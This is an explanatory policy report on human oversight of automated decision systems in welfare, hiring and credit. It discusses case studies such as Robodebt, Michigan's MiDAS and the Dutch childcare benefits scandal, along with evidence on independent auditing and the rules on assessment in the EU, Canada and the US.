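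Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, identify three ways oversight could make decisions fairer. A reviewer may catch bias and error, there is a person to hold legally responsible, and a person can bring empathy to a case. Their example of empathy is a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings at home and extends a deadline. A reviewer can show such empathy only if she can talk to the person concerned or learn facts the software doesn't have.

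Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. They criticise how it divides oversight duties between the companies that develop systems and the organisations that use them. They also find that the Act gives too little detail on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last. They acknowledge that overseers may rely on the system too much, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it.

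### An experiment with recruiters and lenders

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers and to play a game in which they could repay a loan, then used the results to train models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" version took account of gender and nationality, while the "fair" version left both out.

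The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with recommendations from one of the models, and earned more if the chosen applicants had performed well. They told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so participants could see when an applicant lost points for being a woman.

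Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. This limited influence still changed the outcome. Without AI, participants favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

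Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned more by following every recommendation from either AI. But the generic AI's recommendations still led the same participants to discriminate, even though the screen made the discrimination visible. People who reject much of a system's useful advice can therefore still pass on its bias.

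The experiment made oversight harder than it is in some real jobs. Participants saw only the characteristics that the generic AI had used, so they could not draw on an interview or a reference, although many real reviewers also work from the same file as the software. Participants also earned only a few euros, and nobody lost a real job or loan.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving overseers this guidance and feedback, and continuously monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together. Monitoring could reveal patterns that a reviewer can't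 see from a single pair of applicants.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Oversight rules may do harm if officials trust reviewers to catch errors and the reviewers miss them. Green (2022) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 policies. He finds that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, and argues that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about a fraud score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. But in the earlier fraud example, most of the people pursued were honest, even though staff had checked every flag.

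Green also argues that oversight shifts blame from the people who built or bought a system to the staff who use it. One of his examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The officers were at fault if they didn't check the match properly. But if many officers make the same mistake, the managers who chose the software and planned the work around it share the responsibility.

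Another problem is that an agency can avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who does very little. Courts and regulators have narrowed this loophole. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. Under the ICO's standard, a reviewer who approves everything does not count as meaningfully involved. But someone has to discover that the reviewer approves everything, and the case file may show only a signature.

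Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's proposal and reject it.

### Time, authority and information

The main reply to Green is that human review fails because organisations do it badly, and that it can work if reviewers have enough time, authority and information. Green himself cites child-welfare staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The Colorado teams in Grimon and Mills' trial also had useful information that the score lacked, and were free to depart from it. This evidence suggests that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm, but it comes from staff who had more information and discretion than many reviewers have.

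Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through. Suppose a reviewer has seven hours for 84 files, or five minutes each, but a proper check takes 35 minutes. She could properly check only 12 files, and the office would need seven reviewers to check them all. If the office bought the software to save staff time, proper review could cancel much of the saving.

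The office could use the reviewer's time better by deciding which mistakes matter most. If 12 of the 84 recommendations are refusals, she could check every refusal and let the approvals through. This would protect claimants from wrong refusals but would miss overpayments, so the office should also check a random sample of approvals. By law, the office would have to treat the unchecked approvals as automated decisions.

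Reviewers also need a reason to use their own judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could get AI advice that was usually wrong. Access to it almost eliminated their willingness to say they didn't know. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people sought the advice less, gave more accurate answers and admitted uncertainty somewhat more often, though still far less than people without AI. But a bonus made no difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment, so rewards don't reliably solve the problem. An official may find it easier to act on her doubts if she can ask for another document instead of having to approve or refuse at once.

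An agency can test its own reviewers. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. A benefits office could mix files with recommendations it knows are wrong into the normal queue, and remove them before any decision took effect. It would also need to count how often reviewers overturned correct recommendations. If reviewers caught only half of the wrong refusals in the test, the office could expect many real ones to reach claimants, who would have to notice the mistake and appeal.

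## How errors fall on people who can least contest them

A claimant who loses a benefit because of a system's error has to notice the mistake, work out what caused it and persuade an official to reverse it, often with no income. Some people can do this far more easily than others, so two groups facing the same error rate can suffer very different amounts of harm.

### Why equal error rates do unequal harm

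Governments check some people much more often than others. A salaried employee may deal with the tax office once a year, while a benefit claimant may have to report her earnings every fortnight. If 5 per cent of checks go wrong and the errors are independent, someone checked once a year has a 5 per cent chance of a wrong result, while someone checked six times has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁶). If irregular earnings cause the errors, the system may wrongly flag the same people repeatedly.

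The people whom agencies check most may also appeal least. The number of errors that nobody corrects is

Uncorrected errors = checks × error rate × (1 − share appealed × share of appeals that succeed)

Suppose an agency checks 1,000 well-off people once each and 1,000 poor people six times each, and gets 5 per cent of the checks wrong in both groups. It makes 50 mistakes about the well-off people and 300 about the poor people. If both groups win 80 per cent of their appeals, but the well-off people appeal against 60 per cent of the mistakes and the poor people against only 10 per cent, 26 mistakes remain for the well-off people and 276 for the poor people.

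Appealing takes time, knowledge and confidence. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, draws on research into these "administrative burdens", which tend to be greatest for people who know little about how public offices work and doubt their ability to deal with them. Waiting for the result is also harder for people without savings, because someone who loses their home over unpaid rent won't get it back when a refund arrives a year later.

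All this assumes equal error rates, but a system may also make more mistakes about poorer people because their records don't fit its assumptions.

### An average that became a debt

The Australian government ran the scheme known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Much of what the public knows about it comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an inquiry led by former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes. The scheme's software took a person's annual pay from tax office figures, divided it equally among the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with the earnings she had reported to Centrelink, the benefits service. If the average was higher and she couldn't explain the difference, the government demanded repayment.

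Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims a benefit only while out of work, and correctly reports no earnings. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Claims a benefit | No | Yes |
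| Earnings reported to Centrelink | – | A$0 |
| Earnings the system assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Supposedly unreported earnings | – | A$1,000 |

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She was entitled to the full A$600 and owes nothing. But with assumed earnings of A$1,000, the system calculates that she should have received only A$150 and was therefore overpaid by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total.

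Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford examined government data for the inquiry and found that almost no benefit recipients with earnings were in that position, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. He adds in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax and academic years don't coincide. People with steady full-time jobs seldom claim these benefits, so the scheme applied averaging mainly to people for whom it was likely to be wrong.

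### Paying first and proving later

An average could reasonably have led an official to ask about someone's earnings, but Robodebt used it as the basis of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. The scheme covered income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might need payslips from a casual job she had left five or more years earlier, at a business that had since closed. Australia had also abolished a six-year limit on recovering such debts. The Royal Commission wanted to restore the limit because it saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors.

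Staff had previously investigated discrepancies between tax and benefit records before raising debts. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the main automated phase had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them, which left no staff in a position to notice when a debt made no sense.

The government collected the money by cutting later benefits, keeping tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. The New Daily (2023) reports that a debt collection agency took A$11,500 from a mother's account in 2017, although she was already repaying her supposed debt in instalments. The Royal Commission recommended that recovery generally be suspended while someone disputes a debt.

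According to Beach (2026) in the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. The two sources probably define the affected group differently, though their totals for the money are close.

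Carney calculates that only about 400 wrong debts, or one in 2,000, reached an independent tribunal. Recipients first had to ask for an internal review, and nobody knows how many did, because the department had not labelled Robodebt cases in its records. An agency that judged its accuracy by the number of successful appeals would have found almost no errors.

The harm went beyond money. Some people went without food, and Beach writes that many deaths connected to a debt have been documented.

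### What officials knew

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required officials to consider what a person actually earned each fortnight. A February 2015 memo to ministers said the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, agreed to develop the plan. Yet the proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later left out averaging, said no legislation was needed and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

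The Royal Commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he didn't ask why the legal position had apparently reversed. In *Operation Myrtleford*, a later investigation of six people, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that in 2017 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

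After the 2017 investigation, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the government continued it. Tribunal members disagreed in about 210 cases, according to Carney, but the government never appealed. These first-level rulings were private, while an appeal could have led to a public ruling that applied to everyone. The government abandoned debts based only on averages in November 2019, two months after its most senior legal adviser found that parts of the process broke the law.

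Overtrust explains little of this. Senior officials had received legal warnings, and the department held data showing how much people's earnings varied. Automation bias can't explain the individual debts either, because no employee reviewed them. Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" for cases where managers automate a task without due regard for the consequences, and that term fits better here than "misuse" by an overtrusting operator.

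Still, some people did treat the averages as evidence. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the Royal Commission criticises internal legal advice on penalties, which seemed to assume that a debt produced by averaging showed that the recipient had failed to report a change in income. The Australian Academy of the Humanities describes high trust in technology alongside deep distrust of welfare recipients. The effects of the two are hard to separate, because an official who expects claimants to cheat will find a false debt plausible whether a person or a computer calculated it. Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Royal Commission found that his language and the drive for savings put pressure on staff.

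### Compensation and unfinished reform

In 2020 the government decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averages and refund what it had collected. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million. Victims sought to reopen the settlement after the Royal Commission released documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts, according to The New Daily (2026).

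People who repaid money they did not owe can receive a fixed A$1,750 without further evidence. Those who repaid nothing, or no more than their recalculated debt, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt claim caused them loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that the law firm running the scheme expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028.

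The obstacles that stop people from contesting a debt can also stop them from claiming compensation for it. About 125,000 people registered for compensation, compared with the 433,000 who faced unlawful debts. One person objected in court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, a step the 2021 settlement had not required. Some people may instead have thought the payment too small to be worth the trouble, or wanted nothing more to do with the case.

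Legal reform has been partial. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. A new tribunal can publish important rulings at every level and must tell ministers and agencies about problems that recur across cases. Departments must help the Ombudsman with investigations. But Carney notes that the government rejected a further proposal to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, so it could still use that secrecy to hide how a future scheme works.

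The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and a body to monitor and audit them. Neither existed in September 2026, when Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) announced a private member's bill to create binding rules. Chaney, an independent, said an algorithm had recently determined older people's care funding for most of a year, and staff could not overrule it. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that the government had still not committed to such safeguards. From 10 December 2026, a change to privacy law will require organisations to disclose some uses of automated decisions, but not how the software works.

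Meanwhile, the government has proposed automating more decisions. UTS (2026) warns that a disability support bill, which parliament debated in June 2026, would let computers make even discretionary decisions. Deciding what support a disabled person needs, unlike applying an age limit, usually requires someone to consider facts that no database holds.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Australia's system notified people that they owed money, but Michigan's MiDAS software went further and issued findings of fraud. The state's unemployment agency introduced it in October 2013 to compare benefit claims with employers' records. Unlike the tools that US states are now trying out on food benefits, MiDAS could issue findings without an employee reviewing the case.

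Some of MiDAS's errors came from spreading the wages in an employer's quarterly report evenly across the quarter. Suppose a worker earned US$1,300 a week for five weeks, lost his job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight. His total pay of US$6,500 averages US$500 a week over 13 weeks, so he would seem to have hidden US$500 of earnings in each week he claimed benefits.

The agency sent claimants questions through their online accounts and gave them ten days to reply. It could find those who didn't reply guilty of fraud. Many had gone back to work and no longer checked their accounts. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits on top of repayment, so a person accused of fraudulently collecting US$3,000 might owe US$15,000. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

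The agency later reviewed its findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages imply about 44,000 wrong findings. The error rate was much lower when staff took part, though nearly half of those findings were still wrong. Staff involvement may not have caused the whole difference, because the agency didn't assign cases to people or software at random. The cases that software decided alone may have included more people who had never seen the questions.

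Overtrust may have contributed more here than in Australia. Fraud requires intent, which neither a mismatch in payroll records nor an unanswered message shows. Managers who let software make fraud findings either believed it could infer intent or didn't mind if it couldn't. They also had a financial reason not to look closely, since penalties brought the agency money. The review doesn't show whether staff believed the software, followed bad rules or had too little time to check.

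Michigan ended the automatic fraud findings in 2015. In 2022, the state's supreme court ruled that people could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement. That is about US$450 for each wrong finding, not counting money the agency refunded separately.

### Nationality in a Dutch risk model

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how a system can put some people at higher risk of a false accusation before an official opens a file. From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a model trained on past applications to estimate the risk that a new one was incorrect. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

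Suppose that 1,000 Dutch nationals and 1,000 foreign nationals are equally honest, but a model selects 50 of the Dutch nationals and 200 of the foreign nationals for review. If officials wrongly accuse one in ten of the people they review, they accuse 5 Dutch nationals and 20 foreign nationals. An audit of the officials' decisions alone would miss this disparity, because their error rate is the same for both groups. If the agency then trained a new model on those accusations, the training data would make foreign nationals seem four times as likely to cheat.

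The rules, rather than the model, made the consequences of an accusation severe. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution to childcare costs. Some parents owed tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

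Officials also came to suspect many of the wronged families without using the model, sometimes because of nationality. After suspecting fraud among a group of at most 150 Ghanaian nationals, they searched the records of about 6,000 applicants with that nationality. In other cases, they investigated all the customers of a childcare agency because they suspected the agency itself.

Overtrust is most plausible at the review stage. Officials saw that an application had a high score but not why, so they couldn't tell whether the applicant's nationality had raised it. Some may have searched harder for mistakes because they assumed the high score was justified. No experiment measured this, and the harsh repayment rules would have ruined families even if officials had distrusted every score. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model for its own welfare checks, then abandoned it.

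### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa's automated checks kept people from receiving a grant at all, whereas governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands mainly accused people who had already received benefits. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020 for people with almost no income, now pays R370 a month, about US$23. Under rules adopted in April 2022, people could apply only online. The agency that ran the grant checked their bank accounts and government databases automatically, and in many cases had to treat the result as final.

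Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the bank check could count any deposit as income. If a woman borrowed money for food, or received money to pass on to her mother, she could lose the grant. Wealthier people have such deposits too, but they don't need the grant, so the check was most likely to harm people who survive by borrowing and sharing.

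The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and Wits University attributes the drop to the new digital process. Automation probably wasn't the only cause, because the April 2022 rules also lowered the income limit. But people without a phone, internet access or digital skills could not easily apply, and anyone the system refused also had to appeal online.

Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules in court. They cited a 33 per cent error rate in the databases and said that officials rejected 99 per cent of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If a third of the appealed refusals were wrong, a sound process would overturn about 33 in every 100 rather than one. The high rejection rate alone doesn't prove unfairness, since most appeals might be weak.

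In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the rules unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the judge, Leonard Twala, said the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people. If he was right, overtrust was not the main cause of the errors, because they helped the government limit spending. Overtrust explains more if officials believed that bank records measured need reliably.

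The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury argued that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The finance minister argued that the state "can't afford to do more" (Nemakonde, 2026, *Sassa SRD grant*). The cost is a serious argument against a larger grant, but a weaker one for refusing people who qualify under the existing rules. If the government must spend less, it can lower the income limit openly and let voters judge that choice.

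The appeal judges asked whether an online-only system unfairly excluded people who couldn't afford a phone. They had not yet ruled by 25 November 2026, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the government was waiting for the ruling before settling its policy on basic income support.

### Policy and technology

Many writers blame Robodebt on people instead of software. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, call the bureaucratic process malign and argue that it was meant, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatise welfare recipients. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina blames poor human judgement about what the machine could do. These explanations call for different remedies. A test might persuade a manager who misjudged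 a system, but not one who already knew about its errors and went ahead. The legal warnings and tribunal rulings fit the second kind of manager better, although the anti-corruption findings were about misleading other officials, not intending to harm recipients.

The rule divided a year's pay by 26, which any clerk could do without a computer. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who says that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. A more accurate model would not have made it lawful to claim debts without evidence of what people had earned.

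Automation increased the number of people the rule reached. Carney notes that staff had calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, while Robodebt produced 20,000 a week. The scheme raised 794,000 debts in four years and four months. At the old rate, staff would have raised about 87,000 in that time. The government could have hired more staff, as Britain has done for its Universal Credit reviews, but their pay would have reduced the savings.

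Automation also made weaker cases worth pursuing. The Royal Commission pointed out that the roughly 20,000 cases staff already reviewed each year had probably contained most of the real overpayments. The remaining discrepancies therefore probably included a larger share of innocent people. The department had a financial reason to leave these cases alone when each one took hours of an investigator's time, but that reason largely disappeared once software could send the letters and recipients had to do the investigating.

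It is less certain that automation made the decisions seem objective. Wits University observes that people often see digital systems as neutral, and a debt calculated from tax records may well look more authoritative than a caseworker's guess. But the experiments comparing AI advice with human advice had mixed results, and none tested whether people are less likely to contest a debt if a computer calculated it. Recipients who paid may have believed the figure, feared the debt collectors or lacked the payslips to disprove it, while others had no choice because the government took the money.

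Software can also make a bad policy harder to reverse. According to Carney, Universal Credit payments to people with intermittent earnings could swing sharply from month to month, but the UK government refused to change how the benefit treats them because rebuilding the system would cost too much.

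## What independent assessment involves and what the law requires

Michigan's software had issued tens of thousands of automatic fraud findings before the state learned that most of them were wrong. Rechecking 100 randomly chosen findings in the first month would have revealed the problem. Some governments now require organisations to assess automated decision systems, usually before using them. But the law mostly lets organisations assess their own systems or choose the assessors.

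### Who does the assessing

In a self-assessment, the organisation that built or uses a system examines it. The organisation's staff know the system and already hold the data, so they can start early and at little cost. They may also reach unwelcome conclusions, as DWP did about its Universal Credit advances model. But DWP also decided how to respond, and it kept the model in use.

A developer or user can instead commission an outside firm. Such a firm meets the basic definition of an independent assessor, but the client pays its fee and may not hire it again after a harsh report.

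An assessor with its own mandate and funding, such as a public auditor or a data protection authority, does not risk losing a client over an unfavourable finding. The Dutch data protection authority was in this position when it found the tax administration's use of nationality unlawful. Such bodies also make mistakes. Australia's Ombudsman had legal powers and public funding but still cleared Robodebt in 2017.

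### How an assessment can go wrong

Suppose a welfare agency must have a fraud score assessed before buying it. If the vendor chooses the assessor, it can shop around for a lenient one. If the score is bad and each assessor has a 70 per cent chance of noticing, a vendor that commissions four separate assessments has a 76 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.7⁴), and it can show the agency only that one. The agency may also choose a lenient assessor if its managers have already promised savings. A regulator could prevent this kind of shopping around by assigning assessors at random from an approved list.

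Whoever pays the assessor can influence the result. A regulator could collect a fixed fee from vendors and pay the assessors itself, so that assessors earned nothing extra for a favourable report. The fee would have to cover the cost of testing, because an assessor who loses money on every test will be tempted to skip some.

The assessor then needs access to the system. Someone who sees only the vendor's documents can confirm that the vendor ran a test, but not that the results were accurate. In a proper check, the assessor runs past cases with known outcomes through the version the agency will use, and someone other than the vendor chooses the cases. The sample must also include enough people from vulnerable groups. Suppose it has 500 cases but only 15 disabled claimants, and the system wrongly flags 20 per cent of such claimants. The assessor should expect three false flags among them,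 but has about a one in six chance of finding one or none.

What the assessor measures matters as much as access. New York City's hiring law requires a comparison of how often a system selects people from different groups, but an assessor could make that comparison without checking whether the selections were right. An assessor who only compared software with its specification would have passed Robodebt, because the software calculated its averages correctly. A fuller assessment would check the legal basis, count false flags and missed frauds in each group, and examine the decisions staff make after seeing the score. It would also need a pass mark fixed in advance, because otherwise the agency could call any false-flag rate acceptable.

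If only the agency sees the report, claimants can't use it in an appeal, and other agencies may buy the same faulty product. Outsiders often don't know which systems exist. Mark and Morison cite a Dutch finding that the public register listed only 5 per cent of the AI systems government bodies had reported.

Finally, someone must have the power to act when a system fails its assessment. If the agency can ignore a bad result, the assessment is only advice. A regulator with that power could suspend the system until it passes a new test and make the agency reopen past decisions. Approval should not be permanent either, since software, rules and claimants all change. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes that approval for systems posing a high risk to human rights should expire after a set time, and that agencies should need new approval before using a system for another purpose.

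### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on assessors' independence comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain polluting factories there have had to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. The safeguards were strict on paper. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Yet factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

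Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the terms of the audit:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
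- Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors. Under both sets of terms, the researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements.

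| | Factory hires auditor | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Auditors hired by the factories reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for airborne particles from their boilers, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings exceeded it. The new terms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though auditors on those terms still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it).

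Some audit firms worked on both sets of terms at once, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower when the factory did not hire them. The improvement therefore can't simply have come from recruiting more honest firms.

Factories also polluted less when their auditors worked under the new terms. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories. The fall was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the legal limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

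The size of the fall is less certain than the effect on reporting, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine, since other samples from the same factories were also very dirty.

The experiment can't show which of the new terms mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no randomly chosen group received the other terms without it. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and factories pay a fixed price.

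### From chimneys to software

Anyone who audits software for the company that sells it has a conflict of interest like the one in Gujarat. The auditors in the experiment remained private firms, so a government could probably get more honest software audits without employing all the auditors itself. It would have to stop software companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, and recheck some of the audits.

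Software is easier to recheck in one respect, because a second assessor can run the same version of a fraud score on the same files and should get the same scores. Emissions vary from day to day, and the colleges usually arrived more than a week after the auditor. But the colleges had instruments that measured pollution directly, whereas an assessor must first establish who committed fraud to know whether a fraud score is right. The regulator also had legal limits to compare the readings with, while few laws set a maximum false-positive rate for a benefits system.

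The Gujarat factories that cleaned up had reason to fear losing their electricity. An honest report on a welfare system may change little if the agency faces no comparable penalty, or if ministers care more about the savings than the errors. Gujarat also had hundreds of similar factories and dozens of audit firms, whereas a country may have only one benefits agency with its own system and few assessors who understand both the model and the benefit rules.

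### The rules in December 2026

None of the main EU, Canadian, US federal or Colorado rules requires a typical hiring tool, credit score or benefits system to have an assessor with its own mandate and funding.

| Rules | Who must assess a typical system | Truly independent? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer; public bodies and some companies also assess effects on people's rights | No | From December 2027 |
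| Canada's federal directive | The department using it, plus an expert it chooses if the risk is above the lowest level | Only partly | Yes |
| US federal agency rules | The agency using it, with an internal reviewer | No | Yes |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Nobody | No assessment required | From January 2027 |

### The European Union

The AI Act classifies many systems used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers assess these systems themselves through "internal control", without an outside body. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation.

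Some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need approval from a notified body, for example when the developer has not fully followed official technical standards. A notified body is an organisation that a government has authorised to check products against EU law. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires it to examine the technical documentation and the developer's quality system, and to monitor the quality system afterwards. The developer may choose any notified body, so this is a commissioned assessment. But if the system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place. AI in medical devices is covered by the safety law for those devices, which often requires assessment by an outside body.

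The organisation using a system may also have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe who may be affected, what harm might follow, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The Act as passed in 2024 requires them to tell a regulator the result, but they don't need its approval. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that amendments in 2026 gave organisations more leeway with these assessments.

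The same amendments, made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before that deadline. According to the law firm Steptoe, the duties will now apply to systems such as hiring tools and credit scores from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

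Developers can also avoid the assessment by concluding that a system meant for a listed area, such as hiring, is not high-risk. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights campaigners, says lawmakers dropped a plan to stop registering these systems in a public database, but reduced the information developers must provide. It argues that having less information will make the systems harder to track. To challenge a developer's conclusion, an outsider would need to know what the system does and why the developer thinks the risk is low.

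### Canada

Canada's directive on automated decisions requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before using a system. The answers place the system at one of four levels, based on its likely effect on people. From the second level upwards, the department must also have a qualified expert review the system, and must publish the review or a plain-language summary before using it.

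The questionnaire is a self-assessment. The peer review brings in someone from outside the project, and publication lets other experts criticise the result. But the department picks the reviewer, who may work for another government body, a university or a contractor. The department's answers also help determine whether it needs a reviewer. A department that underestimates the harm a system could do may therefore not have to get the review that would have revealed the mistake.

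### US federal agencies

An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's office, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, write an impact assessment and monitor the results. High-impact AI includes systems that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or access to public services. Someone at the agency who was not directly involved in developing the system must review the assessment.

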